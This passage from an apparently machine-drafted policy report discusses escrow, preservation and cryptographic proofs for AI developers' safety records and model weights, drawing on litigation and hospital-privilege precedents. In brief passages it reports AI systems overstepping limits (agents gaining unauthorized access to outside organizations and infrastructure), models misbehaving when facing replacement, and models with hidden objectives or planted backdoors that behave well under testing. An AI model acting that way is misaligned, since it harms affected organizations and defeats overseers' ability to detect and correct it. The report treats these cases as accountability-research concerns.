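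These cases suggest that legislators should require AI developers to keep records before offering to protect those records. State laws now require developers to keep little beyond redacted passages, so a privilege for everything in escrow could let companies withhold raw test results that no other law makes them keep. Legislators could require developers to keep test results and incident logs, let courts obtain them, and protect only the extra analysis that a company volunteers after an incident. Kentucky distinguishes the 8-page report from the 40-page analysis in roughly this way.

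### The order to save deleted ChatGPT conversations

The New York Times sued OpenAI for copyright infringement in December 2023. Other news organizations and authors brought similar suits, and a federal court in New York now handles many of them together. The news organizations wanted ChatGPT's output logs because these could show how often it reproduced their articles. But OpenAI normally erased conversations within 30 days after users deleted them.

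On May 13, 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve all output logs that it would otherwise delete. The order covered free and paid consumer accounts and most use of OpenAI's models through other companies' software. It did not affect ChatGPT's enterprise and education versions, or business customers whose agreements barred OpenAI from storing their data. OpenAI's general duty to save new conversations ended on September 26. It still had to keep the conversations it had already saved and continue saving new ones from accounts that the news organizations had flagged.

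OpenAI had told users that conversations they deleted would disappear, but a court order overrode that promise for more than four months. Enterprise customers were better off mainly because of how the court and the parties limited the order, and another judge might have set different limits.

The order also came more than sixteen months after the first suit. OpenAI erased deleted conversations on a 30-day schedule, so it had probably already erased most of those that users deleted between the suit and the order.

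### Twenty million conversations

The next dispute was about what OpenAI had to hand over. It had proposed a sample of 20 million conversations with identifying details removed, according to National Law Review's *OpenAI Loses Privacy Gambit* (2026). OpenAI then wanted to search the sample and produce only the conversations that involved the plaintiffs' work. It told the court that 99.99% of the sample had nothing to do with the case. By that estimate, the newspapers would have received about 2,000 conversations.

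Wang ordered OpenAI to produce the whole sample on November 7, 2025, and refused in December to reconsider, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Fails to Halt Disclosure of 20 Million ChatGPT Logs* (2025). On January 5, 2026, District Judge Sidney Stein upheld her orders, finding them "neither clearly erroneous nor contrary to law", as quoted in ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*.

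Two parts of Wang's reasoning would matter for AI safety records. First, she thought that even conversations without newspaper content could be relevant to OpenAI's defense of fair use, the doctrine that permits some copying without permission. A court trying to learn what people normally do with ChatGPT needs ordinary conversations as well as suspicious ones. Second, she dealt with privacy by limiting disclosure instead of refusing it. Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026) lists three safeguards: reducing tens of billions of logs to 20 million, removing identifying details, and using a protective order to restrict what the parties may do with the evidence.

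Critics doubted that these safeguards were enough. *Judge Orders OpenAI To Give Lawyers 20 Million Private Chats*, a commentary on the November order, argues that a targeted set of logs would have protected privacy much better. The criticism is partly fair, because removing names does not always hide who someone is. But under OpenAI's alternative, the newspapers would have had to trust their opponent to choose the evidence.

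A neutral escrow agent could have eased this conflict. Both sides could have agreed on search terms, and the agent could have run the searches, delivered the matches and published simple counts for the rest. The newspapers would not have relied on OpenAI to select the conversations, and their lawyers would not have needed to receive millions of irrelevant ones. But this would have required much more of the agent than storing a sealed file, because it would have had to understand the data well enough to search it reliably.

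After their victory, the newspapers called for sanctions and asked the court to make OpenAI retrieve potentially millions of deleted conversations, according to Belanger (2026) in *News orgs win fight to access 20M ChatGPT logs*. The combined suits against OpenAI and Microsoft were still pending in November 2026, according to Authors Alliance's *The Big Amici Party in the OpenAI Copyright Infringement Litigation*.

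### Training data in a locked room

OpenAI guarded its training data more closely than the ChatGPT conversations. In 2024, it negotiated rules for inspecting the data with a group of authors who were suing it, and a California court approved them. The authors' lawyers and experts could examine the data only in a secure room at OpenAI's San Francisco office, on a computer without internet access. They had to sign a confidentiality agreement and leave phones and cameras outside. They could take notes but could not copy the data into them.

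In the newspapers' case, OpenAI provided two virtual machines, which are computers simulated in software, and the newspapers' lawyers and experts spent more than 150 hours using them to search the training data. In November 2024, OpenAI engineers erased the programs and search results on one of the machines. OpenAI recovered much of the material, but without the original folder structure and file names, so the newspapers' team had to redo a good deal of their work. The newspapers' lawyers said they had no reason to think the deletion was deliberate. OpenAI blamed a change to the machine's settings that the newspapers had requested.

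The training data survived, and a court can tolerate some lost weeks. But the accident is another reason to have such a workspace run by an independent operator, which could make the same mistake but would have no side in the lawsuit.

### Whom a court can ask for a deposit

In US federal lawsuits, each side can demand documents in the other's "possession, custody, or control". Control can include a document that someone else holds. Each side can also subpoena a relevant document from a person outside the lawsuit who holds it, even if it belongs to another company.

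Suppose Larkfield, the invented AI developer, deposits 2,000 test transcripts with an escrow agent, and the family of someone who died sues Larkfield.

1. If Larkfield still has its own copies, the family can demand them from Larkfield. The deposit makes no difference, except that the family might use it to check whether those copies are genuine.
2. If Larkfield has deleted its copies but may withdraw the deposit whenever it likes, it still controls the transcripts, and the court can order it to get them back.
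3. If Larkfield has permanently given up its right to withdraw them, the answer may depend on where the family sues. Federal courts in California generally ask whether a company has a legal right to obtain a document. Those in New York may also ask whether it could get the document in practice, perhaps because the agent usually does what it asks.
4. In any of these situations, the family can also subpoena the agent. The agent or Larkfield can object that the demand is too burdensome or exposes trade secrets, and the judge can refuse it, narrow it or impose conditions.

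Judges often prefer that a plaintiff ask the opposing party for records first, because burdening an outsider is less fair. But an agent whose whole business is keeping these records would have trouble arguing that producing them was an unreasonable burden. Agents should expect subpoenas and include the cost of answering them in their fees.

If the records are encrypted and only Larkfield has the key, the agent can hand over nothing readable, so the court would order Larkfield to provide the key. If Larkfield had instead given the key to a second outsider, the family could subpoena that outsider too.

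### What a contract cannot promise

A contract can require an escrow agent that receives a subpoena to warn the developer immediately, wait for a court order, disclose no more than the order covers and ask for a protective order. It can also prevent the developer from withdrawing the deposit and specify who pays the lawyers. These terms are worth having, and a certifying body could make them compulsory. But the plaintiff and the judge have not signed the contract, so it cannot stop a court from demanding the records.

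A legislature can stop courts from demanding records by creating a privilege for them. In the BayCare case, Brasher explained that federal judges must apply a privilege that Congress has enacted, even if it makes a plaintiff's case harder to prove, but are reluctant to invent one themselves. The same appeals court had earlier refused to recognize a privilege for hospitals' reviews of their doctors in a federal civil rights case, because Congress had not created one. For the same reason, a privilege created by California's legislature might protect an AI deposit in California's courts but not in a federal copyright suit. Reliable protection nationwide would require an act of Congress.

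A statute could also protect the legal advice a developer receives. Communications between a company and its lawyers are normally privileged, but showing them to an outsider can end that protection. A sealed deposit might not count as disclosure, but this is untested, and careful lawyers would avoid the risk. The 2005 act avoids a similar problem for hospitals because most disclosures it permits do not waive the privilege. An escrow law could include the same rule, or let developers leave legal advice out of the deposit.

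If deposits are privileged, developers should not be able to use the privilege selectively. Brasher warned that BayCare might lose its protection if it quoted its confidential files to defend itself. An AI developer that disclosed one reassuring test from its deposit should likewise have to disclose the related tests that went badly.

### Whether deposits would make people write less

Employees might record fewer doubts if they knew that everything they wrote would go to an outside holder. A safety researcher who would have written "this model scares me" might say it to a colleague instead. Escrow could then leave investigators with worse evidence than they have now.

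Claims that confidentiality encourages health care staff to report errors rest more on opinion than on data. The US Senate committee behind the 2005 act concluded that fear of liability was the main barrier to reporting. The AMA, the largest association of American doctors, reports in *Iowa's highest court says error-reporting document is confidential* that the court reasoned that confidentiality makes hospital staff comfortable raising "any and all safety concerns". In *Ruling could impede efforts to improve patient safety*, the AMA also warned that a Kentucky decision might bring safety work to a halt. None of these statements rests on a count of reports before and after a change in the law, and the AMA represents people who may be sued.

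Later events give the AMA's warning little support. Kentucky's courts kept ordering hospitals to release required incident reports, but Jones's hospital still wrote a 40-page analysis of a single fall. This is only one hospital, and Kentucky had restored much of the protection for such analyses by then. Wilson Elser, a law firm, also says that more and more providers are joining patient safety organizations, although how far the privilege extends is still uncertain.

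Hospital staff also fail to report harm for reasons other than fear of lawsuits. In *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm* (2012), the inspector general of HHS estimated that hospitals' own systems had recorded just 14% of the harmful events suffered by Medicare patients. Staff often had not realized that they should report an event, so legal protection alone would not have produced complete records. The study cannot show what the privilege achieved, because the patients left the hospital in October 2008, before the new organizations were fully operating. A better test of the privilege would compare reports from Florida hospitals before and after the 2017 ruling with those from states where the privilege was stronger.

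The risk to candor is probably smaller for AI developers than the hospital debate suggests, provided that a scheme concentrates on records that software produces automatically, such as test transcripts and activity logs. Those records don't depend on staff being candid. Staff emails are already open to discovery, so cautious employees have reason to watch what they write. Depositing emails would mainly stop awkward ones from disappearing before anyone sues. That could still make some people more guarded, which is a good reason to leave informal messages and early drafts out of routine deposits and rely on court orders to preserve them after an incident.

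## Model weights: commercial escrow, promises to preserve and proofs of retention

A nervous employee might leave doubts or objections out of a written record, but this can't happen with a model's weights, which training produces automatically. With the weights, an investigator can also run the old model again and test it in new ways, which no document allows. An escrow agent could hold a copy, as some companies already offer to do for business customers. A developer could also promise to keep its own old weights, as Anthropic has, or regularly prove to outsiders that it still has them.

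### What an old model can show

Suppose Larkfield's logs show that its model helped a man grow a virus after he claimed to be a vaccine researcher. An investigator needs the model itself to find out whether it would have helped him without that claim. Ku and Siddiqui (2026), in *Verification-Time Dependency on a Disappearing Evaluator*, point out that European law does not guarantee that the model will still be available. The AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to keep technical documents for ten years and logs for at least six months, but it does not require them to keep the model usable.

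A newer model is a poor substitute for the original. Ku and Siddiqui compared how a model and its hosting company's recommended replacement decided the same 50 approve-or-decline cases. The two disagreed on 19, though they had run with different settings, which may explain part of the gap. When a single model received the same case three times, its decision varied in about 2% of cases, and the wording of its reasons varied in 24% to 40%, depending on the model family. An investigator should therefore repeat each test many times and put little weight on a model's account of its own reasons.

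Checkpoints from the middle of training could be even more revealing. A finished model with a hidden objective may have learned to behave well whenever it seems to be being tested. An earlier checkpoint may have the same objective but be less skilled at hiding it.

Earlier checkpoints would not reveal every kind of hidden objective. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs*, an essay on models secretly trained to serve a particular person or government, argues that such tampering is most likely to last if it happens at the end of training, because no later training can weaken it. Earlier checkpoints would then not show the behavior, but they could still help to date the tampering. If a behavior is absent from checkpoint 98 and present in checkpoint 99, investigators know whose access to examine. The essay also notes that developers keep training models after release, so they would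 need to keep saving checkpoints too.

Investigators in 2032 will presumably have better tools, including newer AI models that can examine old weights. But a secretly loyal model that helps build its successors could pass the loyalty on to them, so a developer's latest model might be a bad auditor. Another company's model would be safer, since one attacker is unlikely to have compromised both.

### Research on retired models

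Outside researchers lose access to a closed model as soon as its developer stops running it. Wolfrath, Conroy and colleagues (2026), in *Model Retirement Creates Reproducibility Risk in Biomedical AI Publications*, searched biomedical abstracts for the 50 AI models mentioned most often. In 42% of 8,931 mentions, the developer had already retired the model when the paper came out or was due to retire it within two years. Anthropic retired Claude Sonnet 3.5 in October 2025, and 57 of the 172 papers that used it appeared after that.

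Preserving model weights becomes a problem soon after release because companies retire models quickly. Siddiqui counted 22 retirements at three companies and found a median of about 16 months between release and retirement. The essayist Vale worries that losing retired models will damage accountability and the historical record.

A developer may keep a model's weights on its computers for years after retiring the model. Wolfrath and colleagues recommend using models with public weights for work that must last, and archiving the weights with the paper. Researchers who study a closed model can't archive its weights. An escrow agent could run retired models for approved researchers, much as YODA lets researchers analyze trial data without taking a copy. That should cost far less than keeping every old model available to the public.

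### Escrow for a supplier's customers

Ryan and Sweet, who both work for an escrow provider, write in *Software Escrow* (2024) that companies have sold software escrow since the 1980s. They advise customers who depend on a large language model to have both its code and its data placed in escrow. Few customers could do much with those without the model's weights, because they would have to repeat the training to get a working model.

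Codekeeper's *What is AI escrow?* describes a service that does include weights, along with version histories, training data, prompts, settings and passwords. Codekeeper sells this service, so its description is a vendor's claim. It says that its software updates the deposit every day, and it offers three levels of verification:

1. Automated scans check that all the required files have arrived intact.
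2. Software also tracks changes to the model and its training data over time.
3. Engineers try to rebuild and run the whole system from the deposit in an isolated environment.

Besides bankruptcy, the usual release conditions include a serious breach of contract and a failure to maintain the system. Codekeeper suggests that customers also negotiate for release if the supplier withdraws the model version they rely on or raises prices beyond an agreed limit. When a customer asks for release, Codekeeper notifies the supplier, allows time for a dispute, and then delivers the files. The customer may use them only to keep its own system running.

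The third level of verification is worth copying, and neither ICANN's approval criteria nor California's rules for escrow companies require anything like it. An agent that loaded and ran a checkpoint would know that the file was a working model, and could repeat a few of the developer's recorded tests to see whether the results were similar.

The rest of the service would be much less useful to an investigator. Many suppliers build on another company's model. A start-up whose product runs on Claude can deposit its prompts and settings but not Claude's weights, which it does not have. Customers also mainly want the latest version, whereas an investigator may want one from three years ago, so the contract would have to stop daily updates from overwriting old files. The investigator is also not a party to the contract, and the agent would presumably refuse to open the deposit for anyone but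 the customer without a court order.

### Anthropic's promise

Anthropic's *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) commits the company to keeping the weights of every model it has released to the public, and of every model it deploys for significant internal use from then on, for at least as long as the company exists. Anthropic will also interview each model before retiring it and keep the transcript. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, wrote that these steps went beyond anything he had seen at other AI labs.

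Anthropic's reasons include research on past models, users' attachment to them and the possibility that models have interests of their own. It also reports that some Claude models have misbehaved in tests when they faced replacement. Investigations are not among its reasons, which may explain some of the gaps:

- The promise does not mention checkpoints from during training, or the training data.
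- Anthropic decides what counts as "significant" internal use. An unreleased research model like the one behind most of the Hugging Face break-in might fall outside the promise if staff had used it only in tests.
- No outsider checks that the weights are still there.
- Preserving a model does not give anyone the right to use it.
- The promise ends if the company does, just when a software escrow agent would release its deposit.

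Anthropic has gone further for one model, Claude Opus 3, which it retired in January 2026 but kept available to paying users of its website and, on request, to others (*An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*). It has not promised to do the same for every model, because the cost rises roughly in line with the number of models it runs.

Haggstrom, in *On model weight preservation*, objects that the promise may be too strong. If Anthropic discovered that a deployed model had extremely dangerous abilities, keeping the weights could be reckless, because someone might steal them or the model might copy itself elsewhere. This objection is serious for weights kept on a networked computer, but weaker for an encrypted copy in an offline vault. The most dangerous model is also the one investigators would most need to study. A preservation rule could let a developer destroy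 such a model, but only with a regulator's approval.

### How a developer could prove it still has a file

*Proof of Retention*, a proposal from August 2026, would replace trust in the developer with regular cryptographic proofs. Nobody else would receive a copy of the weights.

The proofs build on hash commitments, which are published fingerprints that reveal any later change to a file. SHA-256, a common method, turns a file of any size into a string of 64 characters, and nobody knows a practical way to make two different files that produce the same string.

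The *INTELLECT-2* project (2025) trained a model on computers in many places. Each computer that generated answers for the training hashed the weights it downloaded and discarded the file if the hash did not match the one from the machines doing the training.

Short records can be guessed from their hashes. Anyone could take the sentence "In 13 of 40 trials the model gave working instructions", replace the 13 with each number from 0 to 40, hash each version and see which one matched. Larkfield should therefore add a long random string to the sentence before hashing it, and keep that string with the original.

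A hash alone doesn't show that the developer still has the file, because it could delete the weights and keep the 64 characters. An auditor has to ask for something that only a holder of the file can supply. A hash tree makes this possible without sending the whole file. For a file of eight blocks, it works like this:

1. The developer hashes each block. It then combines the eight hashes in pairs and hashes each pair to get four, does the same to get two, and again to get one. It publishes only this last hash, the root.
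2. Months later, the auditor asks for block 3.
3. The developer sends block 3 and three hashes: the one for block 4, the one covering blocks 1 and 2, and the one covering blocks 5 to 8.
4. The auditor hashes block 3, combines the result with the three hashes in order, and checks that she arrives at the published root. A forged block would lead to a different root.

A 2-terabyte file cut into 4-kilobyte blocks has 500 million blocks. Each level of the tree has half as many hashes as the level below, so the proof for one block needs only 29 hashes.

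The auditor cannot ask for every block, so she picks some at random. If 1% of the blocks are missing, each check has a 99% chance of landing on a block that is still there, so the chance of detecting the loss with *k* independent checks is 1 − 0.99^*k*. That is about 63% for 100 checks and 99% for 459. The number of checks needed does not depend on the size of the file. But the developer must not be able to predict which blocks the auditor will choose, or it could keep only those.

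Random checks rarely find small losses. If only one of the 500 million blocks is missing, 459 checks have about a one-in-a-million chance of finding it. A proof of retrievability makes small losses harmless. Before building the tree, the developer encodes the file with an error-correcting code, which adds enough spare blocks that anyone could rebuild the original from, say, any 99% of the blocks. The checks will very probably detect a loss of more than 1%, and the file is still recoverable after a smaller one.

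In this simple version, each round of 459 checks shows the auditor about 1.8 megabytes of the weights, or a millionth of the file. More complex proofs avoid showing any blocks. The developer could also encrypt the file before building the tree, but if it then lost the key, it would still pass every check with a file that nobody could read.

*Proof of Retention* argues that proofs of retention are safer than escrow because they create no new copy for anyone to steal, which is a real advantage for model weights. But neither a failed proof nor a fine can bring back deleted weights, and a developer that feared what investigators would find might delete them and accept the embarrassment of failing the proof.

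| | Commercial AI escrow | Anthropic's promise | Proof of retention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has the weights? | The supplier and the agent | Anthropic | The developer |
| How do outsiders know they still exist? | The agent checks the deposit | They have to trust Anthropic | The developer posts regular proofs |
| What if the developer deletes its copy? | The agent still has one | The weights are gone | The weights are gone, and the next proof fails |
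| Who decides on access? | The agent, under the contract | Anthropic | The developer |

### Storing one checkpoint or every checkpoint

A model with a trillion weights takes up about 2 terabytes. *Proof of Retention* estimates that storing a file of several terabytes, with backup copies, costs about $10,000 over thirty years. A hundred checkpoints would take 200 terabytes and cost about $1 million at the same rate, a small sum for a company that spends hundreds of millions of dollars on a training run.

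An investigator who wants to continue training from a checkpoint, not just run the model, also needs the optimizer state, a set of running averages that the training software keeps for every weight. A common method keeps two averages per weight. At four bytes each, they would add 8 terabytes to every checkpoint, bringing the total for a hundred checkpoints to 1,000 terabytes.

Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, explain that a complete history of a model could require a snapshot at every training step, along with the random seeds and the batch of data for that step. They expect this to create major storage problems. In a run of 100,000 steps, the weights alone would fill 200,000 terabytes and cost about $1 billion to store for thirty years at the rate above.

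Hashes take up very little space by comparison, and one for each of those steps would fit in 3.2 megabytes. A developer could publish hashes for every step but store only every thousandth checkpoint. An investigator could then start from a stored checkpoint, repeat the next thousand steps and compare the hashes, but only if repeating the steps gave identical weights. Training the same model twice normally gives slightly different weights, and the smallest difference changes the whole hash. Banerjee and Aarne therefore want research on training runs that auditors can reproduce exactly.

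### What a valid proof leaves open

A proof of retention can show that Larkfield still has the file it registered in 2027, but not that the file is the model the public used. Larkfield could have registered a file of zeros, a safer version than the one it sold, or the wrong file. According to Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026), frontier companies probably can't yet reliably stop someone from swapping a widely deployed model for another.

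An auditor could deal with this by checking, unannounced, that the weights on Larkfield's servers match the registered hash. Banerjee and Aarne would ideally have the hardware enforce such checks. The alternative is to send a cryptographic proof with an answer, showing that the registered weights produced it. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) reports that full proofs of this kind have taken hundreds of seconds per query for models with billions of parameters. The paper's method checks only a sample of the calculation, which cuts the time to milliseconds but gives a statistical assurance instead of a full proof.

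Two newer systems tie the calculation directly to a registered model. *VRMaaS* (2026) does this for reward models, which score other models' answers during training, and lets an auditor check a score without running the private model. *Sable* (2026) does it for language models, but its current version would gradually reveal the weights, so it suits only models whose weights are already public. *Sable* relies on a trusted registry to publish the commitment when the model is released. An escrow agent could run that registry without holding the weights.

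A proof also cannot show that the set of registered files is complete. If Larkfield saved 100 checkpoints and registered 90, all 90 proofs would be valid. An outsider would need independent evidence that the other ten had existed, which the chip-level logging described earlier could supply. Under the scheme in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), the developer would have to produce a training history that led to every logged snapshot, and a hidden run would leave snapshots that the developer could not explain.

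The remaining problem is access, which mathematical proofs can't guarantee. A developer can prove every month that it has the weights and still refuse to let anyone use them, though the proofs would at least prevent it from telling a court that the file no longer exists. Even with a court order, an investigator would need the software that runs the model, the instructions the model received in use and suitable hardware. A registered deposit should therefore include a working copy of the software, tested every few years.

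### Proving which data trained a model

An investigator can use old weights to find out what a model does, but may also want to know why. Forethought recommends that companies record all training data in a form that nobody can secretly alter, partly so that auditors can use it later. If the developer supplies this record, the investigator has to check that the listed data produced the model.

Repeating the whole training run would be the obvious test. But a government that did this for every model would have to spend as much on computing as all the AI developers combined, according to Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*. They define a "proof of training data" as a procedure that very probably accepts a true account of the data and rejects a false one. Under their proposal, the developer gives the auditor the data, the settings and a series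 of checkpoints, and the auditor applies three kinds of test:

1. She repeats the training between a few pairs of checkpoints and sees whether she ends up close to the weights the developer reported.
2. She looks for signs of recent memory. A model is unusually good at predicting text it has just trained on, and this advantage fades. If the developer says that it used certain documents between checkpoints 40 and 41, the model should become better at predicting them at 41, compared with similar text it has never seen.
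3. She checks that the developer began from a starting point and used an order of data that it had committed to in advance. Otherwise it could work backwards to invent a history that ends at the right weights.

These tests can add as little as 1.3% to the computation required for the original run, but they do not provide a mathematical guarantee. Choi and colleagues say that a practical test will almost certainly miss a false account that differs in only a few documents. This is a serious weakness. Banerjee and Aarne cite an experiment by Anthropic researchers in which 250 malicious documents were enough to plant a hidden trigger in models of up to 13 billion parameters.

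As with *ReplayAudit*, the auditor sees the developer's secrets. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023) proposed that a data trust, an independent body that manages data for the public, could do similar checks on a developer's encrypted checkpoints. The paper acknowledged that developers might be reluctant to reveal their training histories even to a trust.

*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) describes the most practical recent system. The software makes a fingerprint of the weights and data at every training step and adds it to a chain of signed records. It also repeats randomly chosen steps to check that they were carried out honestly. A cheater who alters only a few weights will almost certainly change the fingerprint, and one who alters many is more likely to be caught when a step is repeated. Anyone can later ask whether a particular document was in the training data. In a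 test on a model with 2 billion parameters, the software made training take up to 19% longer and use up to 11% more memory.

That overhead is low enough for a developer to accept, but the test model was about 500 times smaller than a trillion-parameter model. The fast version also assumes that the developer cannot break into a disguised program running on its own computers. A frontier developer employs some of the people best able to do this, and its AI models could help them.

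Proofs that need no such assumption are still much slower. The bibliography of *ReplayAudit* gives 122 to 249 seconds per step for one method of proving fine-tuning, so even a short run of 1,000 steps would take between one and a half and three days to prove. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) avoids the problem by proving only how well a registered checkpoint scores on a set of texts, without revealing the weights. Proving the main operations of a model with 13 billion parameters took 131 seconds. The scores are not direct evidence of the training history, but an auditor could in principle use them to look for signs of recent memory.

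A developer would have to adopt most of these methods before training began. Choi and colleagues' method requires the order of the data to be fixed in advance, and Liu and Sharma's relies on records made during the training run. A law passed after an accident could still make a developer hand over its old weights, but it could not create a trustworthy training record for a model that already existed.

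## Applying the cases to one AI developer

A deposit scheme has to settle in advance what a developer deposits, who holds it and who may open it. The hypothetical scheme below involves Larkfield, the invented AI developer from earlier, and an invented escrow agent called Fenwick. Suppose a law takes effect in January 2028, an independent state board, as the certifying body, licenses Fenwick, and Larkfield may sell its models only while it makes proper deposits.

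### What Larkfield deposits

Larkfield's list of records to deposit with Fenwick is based on weighing the harm a thief could do with each record against what an investigator would lose if Larkfield destroyed it. Secrecy alone would be a poor guide. METR (2026), describing its own security, sorts the company data it handles into four classes, and the most sensitive class includes model architectures, training processes, release dates and internal incidents. A leak of any of these could hurt a developer, but an investigator needs the incident records far more than the release dates.

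| Record | Placement | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Transcripts of safety tests, with the scoring code | Deposited in full | Nobody can recreate the original answers |
| Logs of AI agents working inside the company | Deposited in full | Staff or the AI agents themselves might alter Larkfield's copy |
| Incident reports and the logs behind them | Deposited in full | Larkfield has the strongest motive to lose these |
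| Unredacted originals of published safety documents | Deposited in full | They are small, and they prove what the redactions covered |
| Minutes of release decisions | Deposited in full | They show who knew about a risk and who objected |
| Logs of how Larkfield filtered its training data | Deposited in full | They show which rules it applied and how much it removed |
| Model weights and checkpoints | Kept by Larkfield, with a hash commitment at Fenwick | A thief would get the whole model, and investigators can test it at Larkfield |
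| Training data | Kept by Larkfield, with a hash commitment | It is huge, and some of it belongs to other companies |
| Training code | Kept by Larkfield, with a hash commitment | Competitors could use it immediately |
| Users' conversations | Not deposited, unless part of an incident | Years of storage would invade users' privacy |
| Legal advice | Not deposited | Showing it to an outsider might end its legal protection |
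| Informal messages and early drafts | Not deposited | Staff might stop writing down their doubts |
| Passwords and access keys | Not deposited | Thieves could use them and investigators don't need them |

Test transcripts can reveal incidents that nobody noticed at the time. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* reported that Claude models had gained unauthorized access to the systems of three organizations. The company discovered this by reviewing its stored transcripts.

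*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) has a useful list of contents for AI agents' logs: the inputs, each tool the agent used and the settings for it, the results, and the agent's reasoning, including plans it rejected. Larkfield should also record the time of every action. When METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, spent six days at OpenAI after the Hugging Face break-in, they had to estimate these times because the transcripts they received did not include them (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*).

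Minutes are useful even when they contain no scandal. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) suggests checking whether a company's safety framework has ever stopped or changed a decision. If five years of Larkfield's minutes recorded no such case, the framework probably had little influence, however well written it was.

Leaving the weights with Larkfield is the most debatable choice in the table, because proofs of retention cannot restore a deleted model or force Larkfield to run a preserved one. Wijk and colleagues could not question the research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI told them it had deactivated and encrypted the model, and that even its own researchers could not use it. The law would therefore have to require Larkfield to run a registered model for an investigator, in isolation from other systems.

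Investigators could inspect samples of the training material. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) considers how outsiders could work inside AI companies with access like an employee's. It notes that the environments in which a model practices tasks during training are a commercial concern mainly if a company shares them in bulk.

### What Fenwick must prove

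The certifying body applies ten rules to Fenwick, most of them borrowed from working schemes:

1. Ownership: No AI developer may own any part of Fenwick, and Fenwick and its directors may own no shares in a developer. California bans financial ties in both directions between voting-machine makers and the companies that hold their code.
2. Funding: Developers pay a levy to the certifying body, which pays Fenwick. ICANN likewise pays the escrow agent that most domain registrars use.
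3. Conflicts of interest: Fenwick may not audit developers, advise them or sell them other services. Its staff declare their financial and personal ties every year and wait two years before joining a developer. Nuclear inspectors, bank supervisors and auditors face similar waiting periods, as Charnock and colleagues point out.
4. Security: Fenwick keeps sealed files in two regions, on machines with no network connection. Hackers who stole sealed files from the US courts reached them through an online system.
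5. Staff vetting: Fenwick checks the background of everyone who can enter the vault, and nobody may open a deposit alone. California's voting rules require no such checks, a gap that would be dangerous in a company holding instructions for growing a virus.
6. Technical competence: Once a year the certifying body picks a deposit at random. Fenwick must restore it and reproduce one of Larkfield's test scores from the transcripts. Codekeeper sells a similar rebuilding test to business customers.
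7. Insurance: Fenwick must have cover for the estimated cost of a serious leak. ICANN's minimum of $1 million would be far too low.
8. Succession: A second licensed agent already holds a sealed copy, and the state archive takes over if both agents fail. The Budapest Treaty similarly makes a government responsible when a depositary for microbes closes.
9. Inspection: Inspectors may arrive unannounced, as in California, and the license expires after three years, like a patient safety organization's listing.
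10. Loss of status: The certifying body can move the files on the day it suspends Fenwick and hold the hearing afterwards. California, by contrast, gives a month's notice first.

Companies that already store AI records would have to apply like anyone else. The California Secretary of State likewise barred existing holders of voting-machine code from continuing without approval.

Fenwick would also need a yearly report on its controls from outside accountants. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) notes that auditors usually require such a report when another company's platform holds their client's records. The report should not replace inspections. METR has a recognized security certification, yet attackers stole one of its access keys in March 2026.

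The rules on competence and conflicts of interest are hard to satisfy together, because most people who understand a developer's logs have worked for a developer. Charnock and colleagues think excluding everyone with past ties would be impractical, and recommend disclosing and managing them instead. Fenwick could follow that advice for its engineers and be stricter with the few people who control access to the vault.

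### Who may open the deposit

Fenwick receives a signed certificate from whoever has the power to decide whether a request is justified, and checks only that the certificate is authentic. A depositary for microbes relies on a patent office in much the same way.

| Requester | Who decides | What the requester sees | Notice to Larkfield | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator | The head of the state's AI office, who must name the legal duty in question | Records that bear on that duty | The same day | Larkfield may go to court within 10 days |
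| Licensed auditor | The certifying body, which approves the scope once a year | Everything within the scope, and more on request | One week ahead | Either side may go to an adjudicator, who has five days to rule |
| Incident investigator | An independent panel, within 48 hours of a report | All deposited records for dates the investigator chooses, plus tests of the model at Larkfield | Immediate, but without saying which files | Larkfield may contest what the investigator publishes, but not what she reads |
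| Researcher | A scientific panel that Larkfield does not appoint, once the records are three years old | The results of programs that Fenwick runs on the records | 30 days ahead, with the proposal | Either side may go to the certifying body |

The regulator and the investigator have separate routes to the records because the regulator may have missed a warning. The investigator also chooses the period she examines, whereas OpenAI set the period that Wijk and colleagues could examine, which ended on July 13. Their scope excluded related incidents during earlier training and the AI agents' later break-in to OpenAI's own infrastructure.

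An auditor can't list everything she needs in advance. Charnock and colleagues recommend giving evaluators whatever else they ask for unless the developer gives them a specific reason for refusing. Someone neutral then has to judge that reason. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, saw a need for adjudication because some harmless-looking requests could let an auditor reconstruct a model's weights. Larkfield's adjudicator would need a technical adviser to spot such requests.

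The auditor's notes stay at Fenwick, which files them with the deposit. Larkfield then has less reason to fear a leak from the auditor's laptop, and a later investigator can see what the auditor noticed.

Fenwick can borrow a technique that Casper and colleagues describe for giving researchers access. Researchers receive an invented set of transcripts in the same format as the real ones, and write and test their programs on it. Fenwick then runs the programs on the real transcripts and checks the output for dangerous passages. A researcher could count failed tests this way without reading any virus instructions. But she would struggle to notice anything she had not thought to look for, so the panel should sometimes let a vetted researcher read a sample of the real transcripts on Fenwick's premises.

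### Splitting the key among five holders

Fenwick checks each new deposit on an offline machine, encrypts it and destroys the readable copy. After that, Fenwick cannot open the deposit alone. Opening it takes any three of five key holders: Fenwick, the certifying body, an officer of the state court, a university library and a computer-security nonprofit in another state. Larkfield has no share of the key. Only two of the five belong to government, so the state cannot open the deposit alone either.

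The method is called secret sharing, and it uses school algebra. Three points determine a parabola, but infinitely many parabolas pass through any two. Suppose the key is the number 7. A computer picks a random parabola that crosses the vertical axis at 7, such as *y* = 7 + 3*x* + 2*x*². It gives the holders the points at *x* = 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, where *y* is 12, 21, 34, 51 and 72, and then deletes the formula.

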